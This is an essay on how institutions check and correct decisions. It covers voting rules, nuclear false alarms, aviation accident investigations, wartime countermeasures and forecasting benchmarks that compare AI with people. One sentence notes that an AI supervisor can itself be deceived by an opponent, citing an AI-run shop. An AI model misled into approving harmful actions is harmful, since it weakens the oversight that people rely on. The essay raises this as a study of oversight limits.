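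The forecasting data also suggest what makes people err together. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15 per cent more often than forecasters on different teams. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, so similar people may have ended up together. If the effect is real, an agency that wants three separate opinions should worry less about where its analysts trained than about whether they have read one another's drafts. The isolation of Tetlock's experts would then have made their errors more independent, which would have helped anyone who later averaged their forecasts.

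## Checks and balances: dividing a decision among people who can refuse

Redundant judges all do the same work, but someone who can check another person's decision, by refusing or delaying it, may be unable to do that person's job. An auditor who could never run a factory can still refuse to sign its accounts. Her interests may also differ from the manager's, because the manager wants the year to look profitable and her reputation suffers if the accounts prove false. Some arrangements combine redundancy with a check. When a payment needs two signatures, the second clerk rereads the invoice and can also block the payment.

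### Rival ambitions

A difference of interest is central to James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution. Madison thought that written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves. He thought officials in each branch needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, a senator who defends the Senate's powers because they make him important still protects the public.

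Officials lose that motive if they owe their jobs or salaries to the people they are supposed to restrain. Madison therefore wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. He allowed an exception for judges. Their work requires unusual qualifications, which may justify choosing them differently, and a permanent post soon removes any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them.

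Madison was wary of giving the president an absolute veto, because a president might lack the nerve to use it in ordinary disputes and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He preferred to divide power between two houses of the legislature and between the states and the federal government.

Madison argued from a view of human nature rather than from a count of cases. He was also writing about people who want too much power, but many bad decisions come from honest people who misread the evidence.

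### How approval rules trade one error for another

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) models honest misjudgement. Everyone in the model wants to accept good projects and reject bad ones, but nobody can reliably tell them apart. An evaluator approves a project with probability p, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. In a hierarchy, a second evaluator reviews whatever the first approves, so a project goes ahead only if both approve it, with probability p². In a "polyarchy", such as a market with two firms, a project that one firm rejects can go to the other, so it goes ahead if either approves it, with probability p(2 − p).

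Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees, which accept a project when at least k of their n members approve. If each member approves independently with probability p, a three-member committee that decides by majority accepts the project with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose that each evaluator independently approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. The last column of the table shows the number of good projects accepted minus the number of bad projects accepted, from a batch of 100 of each.

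| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 55 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 45 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 68 |

No rule here is best for every purpose. Requiring both approvals keeps out most of the bad projects but loses more than a third of the good ones. Letting either evaluator approve saves nearly all the good projects but accepts half of the bad ones, and with these stakes it does worse than a single evaluator. When good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, "either" beats "both" only if an evaluator's approval rates for good and bad projects add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 1.1.

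A majority vote of three people does better than either two-person rule as long as a bad project costs between about 0.2 and 2 times what a good one earns. Above that range, it is better to require approval from both of two people, and below it, approval from either one. A publisher can afford many failed novels for one success, so it should lean towards requiring only one approval. An airline should require everyone's approval to fly, so that any one of several people can ground a plane.

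Reviewing also costs money. For the 200 projects in the table, the hierarchy makes 310 evaluations, because its second office evaluates only the projects the first approved. The committee makes 600, because all three members evaluate every project. Its extra gain of 13 justifies the additional evaluations only if each one costs less than about 4.5 per cent of what a good project earns. Sah and Stiglitz point out that perfect decisions would be easy if evaluations were free. Because evaluations cost money, every organisation will keep making some mistakes.

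An opponent can add bad projects to those a committee reviews, and Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects before it are bad. A skilled deceiver also makes each bad project harder to recognise. If each evaluator approved 60 per cent of his proposals instead of 30, then 36 per cent would get past both, up from 9, assuming he had to fool them separately. If one forgery fools both, as one fooled the panel of five judges, the second approval adds no protection and 60 per cent get through.

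### False alarms of nuclear attack

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack can also err in two ways, by believing a false alarm or dismissing a real one. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe how the United States divided the decision. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars tracked the missile itself, so a natural heat source that a satellite registered as a missile would probably not appear on radar. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed all the data and sent its results to three other command posts, which also received some of the sensor data directly.

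From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conference calls, most of them about sensor readings, and 147 about possible threats to North America. They held only four at the next level, which included more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none at the highest level, which would have included the president.

Easily reversed precautions needed much less agreement. A controller at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, could order crews to start their engines on any sign of attack, because the crews could switch them off later. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the system came close to requiring approval from "either" decision-maker for reversible steps and from "both" for irreversible ones.

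On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack reached NORAD's live displays. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that accompanied Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who could see some of those readings directly, noticed the mismatch with the displays within a minute, and participants in a conference call dismissed the alarm in under six minutes.

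Other accounts are less clear-cut. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a passage about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, from the memoir of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. An aide woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. According to another National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles.

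Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was defending his own department, so his account may be biased in its favor. He and Gates agree that a second source of information showed the alarm was false. Brzezinski's instinct was to retaliate, but the wait for confirmation gave that information time to reach him.

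A chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip changed some zeros to twos. In the early hours of 3 June, SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then, seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

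The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers, because data reached it by a different route. Hart and Goldwater write that officers at every command post disbelieved the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. One display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

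Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed it minute by minute and found no good explanation for the delay. By about 2.28 a.m. NORAD had said that no sensor had detected anything, but the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference at 2.39 and raised it to the next level at 2.49, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater say that he raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Project finds this too generous and thinks he followed the checklists despite the evidence. When NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration three days later to find the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC started its engines again.

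Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the country was never close to nuclear war. Nobody came near to taking an irreversible step, which supports their conclusion, but officers kept taking reversible ones after they had good reason to stop. Scott Sagan doubts that the safeguards were as good as officials believed. He argues that the same alarm might have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

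*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer automatically sent a false satellite warning of an American attack up the chain of command, apparently all the way to the General Staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov then reported that he judged the alarm to be false. The incident is usually told as the story of one man, as in the Arms Control Association's version, in which Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the warning on.

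He reached that judgement partly by following a procedure. "There was an operations procedure that I had written myself," he said in a 2004 interview quoted in The Register (2013). His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, which if anything made the alarm more believable. But they saw no launches in the satellite's pictures. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

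There were three more command centres above Petrov's. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on a warning alone, as the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) explained in an earlier article. The General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House, a London research institute, likewise describes the danger Petrov averted as a preliminary command.

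Podvig thinks the higher centres would probably have recognised the error without Petrov. Nobody can test that, because the centres had his report and the surviving Soviet record is thin. The institution seems to have made a launch very unlikely whatever Petrov said, but rejecting an alarm that had passed every equipment check took someone who knew what an attack should look like.

Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake, but one centre that obeys could be enough to do harm. Even if each centre has a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one of thirty obeys is 64 per cent.

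### What a check needs against a deceiver

Nobody was trying to fool the officers in these cases, and a faulty chip cannot learn which numbers look convincing. Against an opponent who can, the people acting as a check need their own source of information, real power to refuse and a reason to use it. Madison's essay covers the power and the reason but contains little about information, which decided all three nuclear cases.

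In June 1980, SAC could reject NORAD's numbers because it also received readings directly from the satellites and some of the radars. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a few numbers. A call to NORAD might have settled nothing if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Having another AI supervise the system does not remove the difficulty, because an opponent can deceive the supervisor too, as happened to an agent in charge of an AI-run shop.

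Suppose a company's chief executive nominates the directors, sets their fees and writes the papers they read. The board can legally reject his plans, but it knows only what he tells it, and a director who objects may lose a well-paid seat. If he alone would accept 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, a board that approves whatever he proposes will accept the same percentages. Shareholders could give the directors a reason to refuse by choosing them and setting their terms and fees. The directors would still need auditors who report to them directly, because even an honest and independent board could approve a fraud if all its information came from the chief executive.

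A two-person rule, under which two people must act together to launch a missile or open a vault, is a better check, though only against certain threats. Either person can stop the action by doing nothing. If one officer in a thousand would launch without orders, one independently picked pair in a million would consist of two such officers. But both officers act on the same order, so a convincing forgery would fool two as easily as one. The rule also fails if the two conspire, or if the junior officer is too afraid of the senior one to refuse. Requiring two people also makes a genuine order less likely to be carried out. If each officer would fail to carry it out 5 per cent of the time, the pair would fail almost 10 per cent of the time.

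An opponent can also wear down people's willingness to act on what they see. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers who had dealt well with stray data might not have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who could plant false warnings would have a reason to plant several before attacking.

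### Delay, and opponents who use it

Checks take time, and Sah and Stiglitz note that a project can lose value while it waits, for instance because a competitor gets the patent first. Suppose that each stage of review costs every accepted project, good or bad, a fraction c of what a good project earns. For the 200 projects in the table, one evaluator then gains 50 − 110c. Two evaluators in sequence gain 55 − 146c, because each of the 73 projects they accept goes through two stages of review. Once c passes about 14 per cent, two evaluators gain less than one.

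If the two evaluators work at the same time, they gain 55 − 73c, which is always better than one evaluator alone. A fast opponent is therefore a better reason to have reviewers work in parallel than to do without them. The advantage shrinks if reviewers have to confer. If each of five committee members must brief the other four separately for ten minutes, and only one briefing can happen at a time, the briefings take 200 minutes.

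A patient opponent who wants the institution to do nothing can also turn its checks against it, because he has to win over only one of the people who can refuse. If there are five such people and he has a 5 per cent chance of bribing or frightening each of them, he has a 23 per cent chance of blocking a decision. Madison's fear that someone might abuse an absolute veto applies to every member of a body that requires unanimity.

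In nuclear warning, delay could have been fatal. Missiles from submarines near the coast could have destroyed many American radars and command posts soon after launch, and Brzezinski believed that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. SAC therefore let one controller take reversible precautions immediately. These precautions were themselves dangerous, because the other side might see them. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, starting a chain reaction, a US defence official could not promise that they wouldn't.

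The Soviet Union had even less time, because it had no radars far enough forward to give early warning. Podvig explains that it planned instead to absorb an attack and then retaliate, relying on missiles in hardened silos, backup command centres and several ways of sending the order. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. With those forces in reserve, Soviet leaders could wait to check a satellite's report before acting on it.

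## Error correction: surviving mistakes and repairing them

The Soviet plan was to survive one attack long enough to retaliate, not to do better in the next one. Most institutions face smaller mistakes, which they can survive and learn from.

Institutions correct errors in a cycle. Somebody notices a mistake, and people contain the damage. Investigators diagnose the cause, and someone with authority changes a rule, a design or a training course. The organisation then has to remember the change, so that staff who never saw the original mistake don't undo it. Containment often comes before anyone understands the cause. A hospital that sees several patients react badly to a drug can stop using the batch that afternoon and find the contaminant weeks later.

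### The crash of Delta Flight 191

On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 flew beneath a thunderstorm while approaching Dallas/Fort Worth and entered a microburst, a narrow column of sinking air that spreads outwards when it hits the ground. *Lockheed L-1011*, a page in the accident library of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the last minute. An aircraft entering a microburst first meets a headwind, which raises its airspeed, so a pilot trying to hold a steady approach cuts the power. The aircraft then meets sinking air and a tailwind, just when it needs that power. Flight 191's airspeed rose to 173 knots, the crew pulled the throttles back almost to idle, and the aircraft then lost 44 knots in ten seconds. The crew recovered, but a second set of gusts drove the aircraft into a field more than a mile short of the runway. The crash killed 137 people, including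 a driver on a nearby highway.

People had noticed windshear, a sudden change in the wind over a short distance, and partly diagnosed it ten years before Flight 191 took off. Between 1964 and 1985 it contributed to more than 30 accidents and incidents, which killed over 500 people. Flight recorder data helped investigators recognise it in a 1973 accident in Boston, and the study of a 1975 crash in New York led meteorologists to describe the downburst, whose small, intense form is called a microburst.

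The safeguards against windshear had worked badly. Airports had wind sensors around their runways, but the warnings came too late for an aircraft about to land. Airlines taught pilots about windshear, but some of the training encouraged them to fly through it and return to the approach path when they should have escaped.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, adopted its report on the crash in August 1986. Investigators faulted the crew for continuing towards a storm where they had seen lightning. They also found that Delta's rules for avoiding thunderstorms did not specifically cover storms close to an airport, and that the airline had set no limits for when its pilots should abandon an approach. If the investigators had stopped at the crew's error, the next crew would have flown with the same training.

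The FAA proposed new rules in June 1987. They took effect in January 1989, and airlines generally had until January 1991 to comply. Section 121.358 of the federal regulations requires airliners to carry equipment that warns of windshear and guides the pilot through it, equipment that detects it ahead, or both. Section 121.424 requires airlines to train pilots in windshear manoeuvres. These rules and the simulator sessions that follow from them preserve what the industry learned, and they apply even to crews born after 1985.

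NASA's *Wind Shear Accident Was Catalyst for Technology* credits the airborne systems, better ground radar and improved training with having "virtually eliminated" windshear accidents to US airliners. NASA has an interest in the technology's success because it helped develop the airborne radar, flying a Boeing 737 through some 70 microbursts to test it. A microburst still brought down USAir Flight 1016 at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, killing 37 people, but the basic claim is sound. The correction took about fifteen years, from the New York crash to the compliance deadline.

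No pilot could have made this correction alone. Few pilots ever meet a strong microburst, and the crew of Flight 191 died before they could use what they had learned. Two other aircraft had landed through the same rain in the two minutes before the crash, which suggested to their pilots that the approach was safe. A simulator test in 1985 might have ranked pilots by how well they regained the approach path, even though trying to regain it was the wrong manoeuvre.

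### Warnings without a response

Forty years later the FAA had far more data about another hazard and did not act on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the NTSB's chairwoman (Homendy, 2026), traces the warnings to 2013, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of the airport's tower controllers then proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the runways. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to movement on the ground.

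A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on one of the runways. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 cases of a helicopter on the local routes coming within 500 feet of an aeroplane, but before the crash the FAA had not used those data to track such encounters. Another FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a regulation, and they classed none of the events as a near collision.

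The tower had also lost a check on combining controllers' jobs. Until 2023, a supervisor who assigned both helicopters and aeroplanes to one controller had to record the time and the reason. Homendy reports that dropping this requirement probably made combining the jobs routine. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were present to split them.

After the crash, the FAA immediately contained the risk by closing the stretch of river to most helicopters. It removed that part of the route from its charts in March 2025 and made the restriction permanent with *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026), which took effect six days before the first anniversary of the crash.

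A broader remedy, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008, has moved more slowly: equipping aircraft to show pilots the traffic around them. In a simulation of the collision, this equipment first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for the warning they actually received. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, a bill to require the equipment failed by one vote in February 2026, days after the Pentagon withdrew its support over cost and security. Congressional leaders reached an agreement in principle that November, but AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported in December that they had not settled the provisions on military aircraft.

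In both cases, investigators worked thoroughly once people had died. It was harder to get someone to pay for a change beforehand, when the evidence was a list of near-collisions. These two accidents show that an institution can have the information it needs and still not correct itself. They can't establish how often warnings succeed, since a hazard that is removed before it causes an accident never gets investigated.

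### Improvement by replacement

A field can also improve without any of its organisations learning. Customers leave a bad shop, it closes, and a better one opens. Suppose that five of ten equally large shops sell 80 units per worker and five sell 120, for an average of 100. If two of the weaker shops close and two that sell 120 replace them, the average rises to 108, although no surviving shop has changed.

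Something like this happened in American retailing in the 1990s. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all of the sector's growth in labour productivity came from more productive new establishments displacing much less productive ones. But an establishment is a single store, and their working-paper version, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, adds that much of the replacement took place within firms. A chain that closes old stores and opens better ones may therefore be correcting its own errors, even though this counts as selection among stores.

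Elections let voters replace a government in much the same way, while the courts, the tax office and the archives carry on. But selection needs alternatives and a way to tell which organisations are failing. The United States has no second FAA to take over if the current one performs badly. In an unverifiable domain, a poor planning ministry may last for decades because nobody can show that another would have planned better. Selection also requires that failures don't spread. If one bank's collapse brings down the others, no better-run bank is left to replace it.

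Scores for individuals don't measure either process. In the shop example, a test of the managers who stayed would give the same results before and after, even though the field had improved by 8 per cent. An employee's score also can't show how quickly the organisation finds and fixes its mistakes, because no single employee has that ability. Measuring it would require watching the organisation through several failures.

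### Living long enough to learn

Every correction takes time, and harm continues in the meantime. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the total before repair is

harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until the repair works).

An institution can correct a mistake only if the damage done before the repair is less than it can lose and still function. For example, if an attack destroys 1 of an institution's 100 units each day, and defenders find it after 20 days and fix it after another 10, the institution loses 30 units and keeps 70. The same attack at five times the speed would destroy all 100 units by day 20, when the defenders first notice it. To limit the loss to 30 units, they would have to find and fix the problem within six days.

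If defenders can contain the slower attack as soon as they notice it, cutting further damage by four-fifths, they lose 2 units instead of 10 over the last ten days, and their total loss falls to 22. Containment doesn't help against the faster attack, because defenders have nothing left to protect by the time they notice it. They need earlier detection or larger reserves against that attack.

A fast response matters even more when harm spreads. If an attack has destroyed one unit when it starts and the total doubles every five days, stopping it after 15 days instead of 30 reduces the loss from 64 units to 8, or by seven-eighths.

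The true limit is often well below 100. A bank with capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets becomes insolvent if it loses slightly more than 8 per cent of them. Aviation is unusually well placed because a crash rarely damages other aircraft and airlines can keep flying while investigators work. The condition concerns the survival of the institution, so it can be met even when people inside it die, as 137 did in the Dallas accident.

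### High reliability and normal accidents

An organisation can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. A nuclear war would violate that condition within hours, so no military can plan to learn from one. Some researchers think organisations can still run technology this dangerous safely for as long as they need to, while others think a disaster will eventually happen.

The optimistic school began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the research and that the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They spent long periods watching air traffic controllers, the crews of navy aircraft carriers and the staff of an electricity company with a nuclear plant, all of which had far fewer disasters than their work seemed likely to cause. In 1991 La Porte and Paula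 Consolini described how authority shifted in these organisations. In quiet hours people followed rank. When aircraft were landing in quick succession, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, even if that person was junior. If something went badly wrong, people switched to a rehearsed emergency drill.

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, attributed the carriers' record to "heedful interrelating," meaning that each person acts with the whole system and other people's work in mind. A deckhand working this way attaches an aircraft to the catapult while thinking about what the pilot can see and what the catapult crew will assume from his signal. Weick and Roberts argued that errors become rarer as people do this more carefully.

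The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a bleaker view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that serious accidents were rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant is both, whereas a university is complex but has plenty of slack, and a dam has little slack but is fairly simple. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict drill, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could supply both.

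| Subject | High-reliability theorists expect | Normal-accident theorists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They make up for parts that fail | They add interactions that nobody foresaw |
| Discipline and culture | Trained crews can follow drill or improvise as needed | Drill and improvisation conflict |
| Learning | Near misses and exercises teach people to do better | Ambiguity, blame and secrecy distort the lessons |
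| The long run | Good organisation can prevent disasters | A disaster will happen sooner or later |

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that seemed to favour the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. If even this record hid serious failures of the kind Perrow expected, that would be strong evidence for his theory.

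Sagan found records of false alarms in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters thought war had begun. They were preparing to take off when an officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

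The test tape incident counts especially against the view that organisations learn from near misses, because seventeen years later test data reached NORAD's live displays and set off the alarm of November 1979. Sagan attributes such failures partly to motives. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he argues that members of these organisations have narrow interests that restrict what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. An officer who reports a dangerous mistake may damage his unit or his career. In his book, Sagan also describes political manoeuvring and cover-ups.

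Defenders of the high-reliability view can point out that none of these incidents ended in a launch. Each school can claim the officer in the car as evidence, because it is hard to tell whether he was a safeguard that worked or a piece of luck. Sagan was also looking for close calls, so his method could not show how many alerts crews handled without trouble.

The clean record itself proves little. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would be 96 per cent, but the chance of a war in the next thousand years would be 63 per cent, and it would keep rising over longer periods. The organisation could therefore be highly reliable and still be almost certain to have an accident, given enough time. Sagan's own prediction that a serious accident would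 occur "over the long run" is also hard to test, because no number of safe years can refute it.

Engineers have criticised both schools. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason, developed earlier by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), is that the organisations in the original studies had more slack than people assumed. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to react to a pilot's mistake. Air traffic control's good record may therefore owe as much to that spacing as to the controllers' care.

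The Washington collision fits this criticism. It happened where the spacing had shrunk to tens of feet and controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. It also illustrates the engineers' point that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The airliner's collision-avoidance equipment worked as intended, but it was designed not to tell the crew to climb or descend when the plane was below 900 feet. Even so, NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes the collision as the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. Twenty-three years is a long gap for a system that handles thousands of airline flights a day. It is better evidence of learning than anything in the nuclear record, because aviation has had enough accidents to learn from.

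### Opponents who change their methods

Microbursts do not adapt, so once pilots knew how to escape one, the lesson stayed true. An enemy, however, has good reason to make such lessons scarce, misleading or out of date.

In the Battle of the Atlantic during the Second World War, German submarines, or U-boats, spent much of their time on the surface, where they could travel faster and recharge their batteries. In June 1942 British aircraft began using radar together with a powerful searchlight to catch them there at night. By the autumn the Germans had responded with a receiver called Metox, which picked up the radar's signal and gave the crew time to dive. In early 1943 the British began fitting a new radar with a much shorter wavelength, about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew most of the others from the main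 North Atlantic convoy routes.

His staff had to work out why. An airliner leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, but a sunken U-boat usually left nothing except a missed radio report. There were also several causes. The Allies had more long-range aircraft and escort ships, and they were reading much of the U-boats' coded traffic, although German inquiries repeatedly concluded that the code was secure. German engineers had recovered one of the new radars from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam in February. Yet in August the navy believed a captured British airman who falsely told interrogators that aircraft were homing in on faint signals from Metox. Tests confirmed that Metox did give off signals, so the navy ordered crews to switch it off. A receiver for the new wavelength reached the U-boats that autumn, but by then the Allies were much stronger.

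The British could be slow to replace a broken cipher too. Until June 1943, when the Admiralty changed the cipher, German codebreakers read much of the radio traffic that directed Allied convoys. Convoys had sailed into waiting U-boats for months, but it was hard to tell whether the cause was a broken code or bad luck.

Metox protected the U-boats for about half a year, and the Germans then took about as long again to field its successor. Success in such a contest depends on how long a correction takes compared with how long it stays useful, as it does for software makers racing to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. If an opponent changes methods every nine months and defenders need six months to find and apply an answer, they have a working defence for a third of the time. If the opponent changes methods every six months, they never have one, even if they diagnose every attack correctly.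 Their work still prevents the opponent from safely returning to old methods. A navy that took fifteen years over each correction, as aviation did with windshear, would have had no defence for the entire war.

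## Forecasting: AI measured against individuals, teams and markets

Forecasting is one of the few kinds of judgement on which researchers can compare an AI with a person, a team and a market, and see how much the result depends on the benchmark they choose. Forecasters in a tournament state probabilities, and the events they forecast soon either happen or don't, so researchers can score their accuracy. Nobody can score how well Dönitz's staff reasoned, because they never put probabilities on the rival explanations for their losses.

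### How the scores work

Suppose a bot gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance and a professional forecaster gives it 80. If the ceasefire happens, the bot's Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the professional's is 0.2² = 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.64. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.22 by saying 80.

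Brier scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are harder than others. The forecasting platform Metaculus therefore also scores competitors directly against each other. Under the rules in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a bot's head-to-head score on a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bot's probability ÷ professional's probability).

If the ceasefire happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", and the bot scores 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = +40.5. When the true chance is 80 per cent, the bot loses 2.6 points on average. Scores on single questions vary by far more than that, so establishing a small lead takes many questions.

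An average of −20 means the professionals typically gave the eventual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots, for example 61 per cent where the bots gave 50. An average of −1 means about 1 per cent more.

### What teamwork added

*Expert Political Judgment* studied experts who made their forecasts alone. Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, examined what happens when forecasters talk to one another. He ran it with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others from 2011 to 2015, in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in small online teams, whose members could share information and debate their reasoning. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first year. Because assignment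 was random, the difference can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to join teams.

After that year, the project put its most accurate 2 per cent, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. Tetlock and Gardner report that they became about 50 per cent more accurate. This figure is harder to interpret, because the project selected these people for their scores, and they may also have worked harder after being named superforecasters. Prediction markets beat the ordinary teams by about 20 per cent, and the superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent. A well-chosen team can therefore outperform a larger and more elaborate forecasting system.

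The advantage also grew with the time horizon. According to the Hindustan Times, a study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The teams had no budgets, ranks or specialised departments, so the experiment measured the effect of discussion but excluded most of what an institution adds. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius made a better-known claim about a real institution in 2013. Without naming his source, he wrote that superforecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret information.

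The published evidence supports a weaker claim. Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with prices on a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff, and the project's best method of combining forecasts was more accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review of this evidence, notes that when the project's volunteers traded on a market, they did only about as well as the analysts did on theirs. The advantage may therefore have come more from how the project combined its forecasts than from who made them. The comparison also left out the review that analysts' drafts normally go through.

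### ForecastBench and its human baseline

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the same name that releases new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least a tenth, come from datasets. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

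In July 2024 the researchers gave 200 questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, and took the median forecast of each group. The superforecasters' median scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best language model 0.122, where lower is better. That model had access to the market's forecast on the market questions, and the best model without that access scored 0.136.

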